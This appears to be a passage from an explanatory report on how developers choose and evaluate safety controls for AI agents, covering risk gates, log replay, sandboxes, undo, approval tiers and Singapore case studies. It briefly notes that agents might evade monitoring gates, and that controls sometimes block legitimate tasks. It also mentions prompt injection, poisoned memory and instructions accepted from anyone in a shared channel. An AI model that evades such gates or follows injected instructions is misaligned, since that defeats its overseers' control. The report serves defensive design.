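IMDA recommends a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately. These tiers are sensible, but small edits to a prompt can have surprising effects. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that ended an episode when the agent's next action looked too risky. Mentioning the gate in the agent's prompt increased the share of episodes the gate ended from 38% to 45%, although the number of harmful episodes didn't change. The shop should therefore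 run its standard tests even after a minor edit.

### Gradual rollout

IMDA advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, by limiting who uses them, which tools they have, or which systems they can reach. When GovTech Singapore introduced coding agents in October 2025, it initially let only its own employees use them, only on lower-risk systems and without MCP servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a way to connect agents to approved servers. By May 2026 it was starting to extend access to other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

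The shop could give a new model 5% of its tickets and let it draft replies but not pay refunds. A short trial can't rule out rare failures, though. If 300 tickets pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean two a day once the model handles all 200 daily tickets.

### Predicting the effect of a new control

Before tightening a control, a developer might look through old logs to see what the new version would have stopped. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao and colleagues show why this can give the wrong answer. They replay each logged episode until the new rule would first act differently from the old one, which leads to one of three cases:

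1. **The rules never differ.** The logged outcome still applies.
2. **The new rule stops the agent.** The developer has to decide how to count the unfinished task, and the log must show whether any harm came before the stop.
3. **The new rule refuses an action and lets the agent try again.** The log can't show what the agent would have done next, because the refusal never happened.

Logs that record when harm occurs can support a much tighter limit on the harm rate than logs that record only whether it occurred. In one test of a stopping gate, logs that recorded harm at each step were enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate would be at most 6.4%. When the same logs recorded only whether harm had occurred at some point, the lowest limit that could be established was 15.9%.

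For the third case, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes of an agent running commands in a sandbox without a gate. They saved a copy of the sandbox before each step that a monitor had scored as risky. They then considered two gates that would refuse risky commands but allow two retries. For each gate, they reran only the episodes it would have interrupted, starting from the saved copies. They would approve a gate if they could be confident that it kept harm to 25% or less and task success at 37% or more.

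| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes the gate would interrupt | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm rate, predicted with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

For gate 2, the log was enough to determine the outcome of 4,363 episodes, of which 410 were harmful. The reruns added another 730 harmful episodes, so the predicted rate was 1,140 ÷ 7,200 = 15.8%. Zhao and colleagues fixed both predictions before looking at the live results, and both matched those results within their chosen margin of 1.5 percentage points. A simpler method that counted every refusal as a stop would have underestimated the harm and approved gate 1.

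With the log available, the reruns needed 15% as many calls to the agent as full live tests of both gates. But the saved copies took up 441 gigabytes, which a more selective rule for saving them would have reduced to 173.

Old logs are much less useful for predicting the effect of a new model. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the same inputs, it reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so each episode would have needed new runs or other evidence. The agents in these tests weren't trying to evade the gates, and an agent that was trying to evade them might respond differently to a refusal.

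Suppose the shop wants to lower its automatic refund limit from £50 to £30, and 100 of its last 1,000 tickets included a refund between those amounts. The log can't show how those 100 tickets would have ended under the lower limit. If 20 of the other 900 ended badly, the share of all 1,000 tickets ending badly under the new limit could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. The shop could rerun the 100 tickets with a copy of the database and a fake payment tool, to see whether the agent passes the claim to staff or offers the customer a smaller refund instead. It would also have to simulate the customers' replies, so its prediction would be less certain than one for an agent working alone in a sandbox.

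## How developers choose controls in practice

Most development teams have less time for each control than the shop did, because they work to deadlines with limited staff. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about how they choose controls. Customer support and information technology were the most common fields, with seven developers each. All 35 had built agents for other people and had worked on the risks, whereas the survey of approval habits covered 203 developers who use coding agents.

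### The bow-tie exercise

Before the interview, each developer chose from a list of eight principles the three that most concerned them for their product, and rated how relevant the associated risks were. During the hour-long interview, they ranked five relevant risks by importance, then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce.

The risk goes in the centre of the diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For each cause, the developer adds preventive controls, which make the risk less likely. For each consequence, they add protective controls, which limit the damage. If the shop did this for wrong refunds, part of the diagram might contain:

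| Side | Entry | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A script misreads a delivery date | Preventive: software checks the courier's own record before paying |
| Cause | The payment provider times out and the agent repeats its request | Preventive: each claim has a unique number, so a repeat doesn't pay twice |
| Consequence | The shop loses money | Protective: automatic refunds stop at £500 a day |
| Consequence | Fraudsters learn that small claims succeed | Protective: staff regularly compare refunds with the parcels the courier confirms it lost |

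The ARC framework starts with a capability and leads developers to risks they may not have considered. A bow-tie diagram starts with a risk the team already knows about, so it can't reveal risks the team has missed. Its advantage is that the right-hand side makes the team plan for what happens if the preventive controls fail.

### What the IBM developers did

Lee and colleagues counted how many developers described each kind of control. These were some of the main ones:

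| Control | Developers (of 35) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's adaptability | 15 | Replace free planning with a fixed workflow |
| Validate its actions | 14 | Have a second model check the agent's explanation against its recommended steps |
| Make its work visible to users | 13 | Show the sources behind an answer |
| Filter data flows | 11 | Replace personal details with dummy data |
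| Control access | 9 | Let the agent retrieve only what its user may see |
| Limit its tools and surroundings | 8 | Give each tool one narrow purpose |
| Require human confirmation | 7 | Ask before running a delete function |
| Set easier goals | 5 | Narrow the problem the agent works on |

Another 14 used ordinary software practices such as backups, monitoring and code review.

The counts are a poor guide to how common each control is. Each developer drew a bow-tie for only one risk, so a developer who chose the risk of slow responses might not have mentioned that the agent also needs approval for payments. The count of seven for human confirmation therefore doesn't mean that only a fifth of the teams use it.

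Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. When ranking risks, 14 considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures in live use, 11 legal compliance and nine business aims. Some ranked a risk higher because they didn't know how to reduce it. If the shop put the product's success first, it would probably fix wrong refunds before comparing refusals between groups of customers, since unfair refusals may never show up as a fault in the product.

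Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy. The point about privacy needs some qualification, because 14 developers named leaks of personal or confidential information as a risk. One prioritized such leaks because clients worry about them.

### What held them back

The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 developers mentioned. Controls add complexity to an already complicated system, and someone has to maintain them as attacks change. Twelve said that controls could make the agent perform worse, and nine had put off work on risks because of time pressure.

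Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many controls, including agents that validate other agents, rely on language models and can make the same kinds of mistake as the agents they check. One developer called this "introducing another point of failure". Thirteen said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and ten struggled to assess the risks. A developer of a legal agent, for example, had almost no way to tell which answers were correct.

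Responsibility was often unclear too. Fifteen developers described risks in components that other teams had built, or that they considered outside their job. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a simple record that could help. Each row covers one workflow and names the person who answers for the agent's actions. It also states how independently the agent may take each kind of action, where a person can approve or reverse it, what risk remains, and when the permission expires.

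The interviews come from one company, which already had an AI ethics board and governance software. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had experience addressing agents' risks, so other developers may do less to address them. The study relied on developers' own accounts. The three researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although colleagues from outside IBM helped develop the themes.

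### Whether controls make agents less useful

The main finding is that developers often reduce an agent's risks by removing what makes it useful. One developer replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. This made the product more adaptable but its results less repeatable, so the agent now follows a predefined workflow. Another said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is.

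Fixed workflows, fewer tools, easier goals and human confirmation all reduce what an agent can do or decide by itself. Showing sources to users and filtering out personal details that the task doesn't require limit it much less.

Several experiments have measured how many tasks agents complete with and without rules enforced outside the model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks calls against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Sapien* (2026) generates a policy for each task, and *SkillGuard* (2026) blocks anything that an add-on's list of permissions doesn't cover.

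| System | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD*, explaining each refusal | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| *LEANGUARD*, refusing without explanation | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| *Sapien*, on a set of 20 tasks with four models | 45 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| *SkillGuard* | 87.1% | 80.6% |

The losses are small, and the first could easily be due to chance. Explaining a refusal seems to help the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. When Sapien blocked legitimate work, it was mostly because the model writing the policy had made wrong assumptions about data it hadn't seen. With SkillGuard, Codex completed fewer tasks, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI completed as many as before.

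In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents broke rules in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the test, when the rules weren't enforced. Enforcing the rules prevented these violations and slightly raised the agents' usefulness on all three benchmarks, though some of the gains could be due to chance. Stricter designs, such as SPA, can make agents much less useful.

These experiments are consistent with what the IBM developers said, because a benchmark fixes the agent's job in advance. If a team decides that its agent may only draft refunds, the agent can complete every task it receives and still save staff less work than if it could also issue them. The developers were often describing this kind of loss.

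### Isolation and undo

A sandbox restricts an agent, but it can also let the agent work with fewer interruptions, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. GovTech found that approval requests burdened the people using its coding agents, so it let them choose sandboxes built into the operating system. According to IMDA, agents in these sandboxes can run some commands without constantly asking for approval.

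Being able to undo an agent's actions could have a similar benefit. One IBM developer reduced risk by ensuring that anything the agent did could be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes of reversibility, from R0 to R4. By default, its gate sends actions in the three least reversible classes to a person for approval and leaves the other two classes to the software's usual rules. Better recovery could therefore move some actions into a class that doesn't need approval.

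However, undoing a change can erase later work, as with Replit's database restores. Repeating a step that seems to have failed is also risky, because the first attempt may have worked without the agent receiving confirmation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, if repeating it has no further effect, or if software removes duplicates. It also describes tests in which restoring an agent to a saved state led to a double payment.

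*Atomix* (2026) compared two ways to recover from faults. Restoring a saved state and replaying the steps let irreversible effects escape in 200 of 500 runs. Atomix, which handles tool calls as transactions, let none escape in 500 runs. The two methods tied on task success at a low fault rate, so a developer who measured only completed tasks could have missed the difference.

Few systems can reliably undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents' memory and stored state, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Even fewer could reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. Undo is a good reason for the shop to let its agent hide records without staff approval, but a weak reason to let it send more emails.

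### Deployments from the Singapore framework

The IMDA framework includes case studies in which organisations describe their own agents. Dayos, a company that automates business software, gives the clearest example of basing an agent's autonomy on whether its actions can be undone. Its agent handles the company's internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

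| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Account updates, failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Live deployments, security changes | Nothing |

The first tier is less safe than it looks. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access doesn't undo what they read or copied while they had it. The person who confirms the action is also the one who wants access, so their confirmation doesn't protect the company. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate.

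Four other examples show how the choice varies with the capability:

| Example | Capability | Risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCBC, a Singapore bank | Read customers' financial documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth | Inaccurate analysis | Agents have narrow tasks and can't start work themselves; people make every decision |
| GovTech | Write and run code | Manipulated agents, invented output and compromised MCP servers | A limited first release, central logs, and approved servers |
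| Tencent's CodeBuddy | Write, test and deploy code | High-stakes or irreversible actions, and approval fatigue | Approval rules that vary with the action and the project |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | Use files, applications and messages on a person's computer | Weak access control, data leaks, malicious add-ons and poisoned memory | A separate device, narrow roles and human approval |

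OCBC doesn't list its risks separately, so its entry is based on the stated purpose of its human checks. Its agents have very little autonomy, but they can still save effort because much of the work is reading documents and writing a first draft. Strict limits on autonomy reduce the benefit less when making the decision is a small part of the job.

GovTech's experience supports the IBM developers' complaint about engineering effort. Its first system for connecting coding agents to approved servers required complex local containers and infrastructure that teams had to host themselves. GovTech simplified it by using the coding tools' own sandboxes and, where available, a managed gateway.

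CodeBuddy lets users or organisations set default permissions for each project. A prototype without live credentials might allow routine file edits, while a project with access to secrets or live systems would need stricter approval. This reduces approval prompts where mistakes matter less, but it depends on someone classifying the project correctly and updating the settings when the project changes.

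IMDA's guidance *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) draws on several organisations' experiments. It explains that, by default, the OpenClaw assistant can open any file that the person who installed it can open. In a shared chat channel, it may also accept instructions from anyone. By late April 2026, a vulnerability database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

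IMDA recommends putting controls outside the agent's reach. The agent should send requests with placeholder credentials, which a separate program replaces with real ones. The off switch, network limits and logs should run in software that the agent can't change. Before deployment, users should ask the agent to do something forbidden and check that the limits hold. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, and advises users to accept the extra risk deliberately instead of leaving permissive default settings in place.

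OCBC, GovTech and Tencent describe their own work, and IMDA had asked for examples of responsible deployment, so their case studies are unlikely to include failures. None of them gives error or incident rates with and without its controls. The case studies are therefore better evidence of how organisations reason about controls than of how well the controls work.

### What agent makers disclose

A company that buys an agent can't always find out which controls the agent has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent general-purpose agents, as of 31 December 2025.

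| What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Documented defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |

Approval rules varied with what the agents could do. Some coding agents asked for approval before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only before riskier steps such as logging in or paying. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents often left the choice of controls to the customer. Of 13 such products, seven described optional guardrails but no sandbox. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval by default, but a business can let automatically triggered agents run without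 it.

Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank. A blank means Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so the maker may still have the control. They didn't test the agents, and only four companies sent substantive corrections or comments. The index excludes agents built for a single field, and many of the products have probably changed since.

A later review, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), examined the controls offered in 21 production systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let people configure the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 let people write policies. None used trust labels on data, although this is one of the approaches researchers study most. The engineering effort that the IBM developers described may be one reason companies haven't adopted labelling systems such as FIDES.
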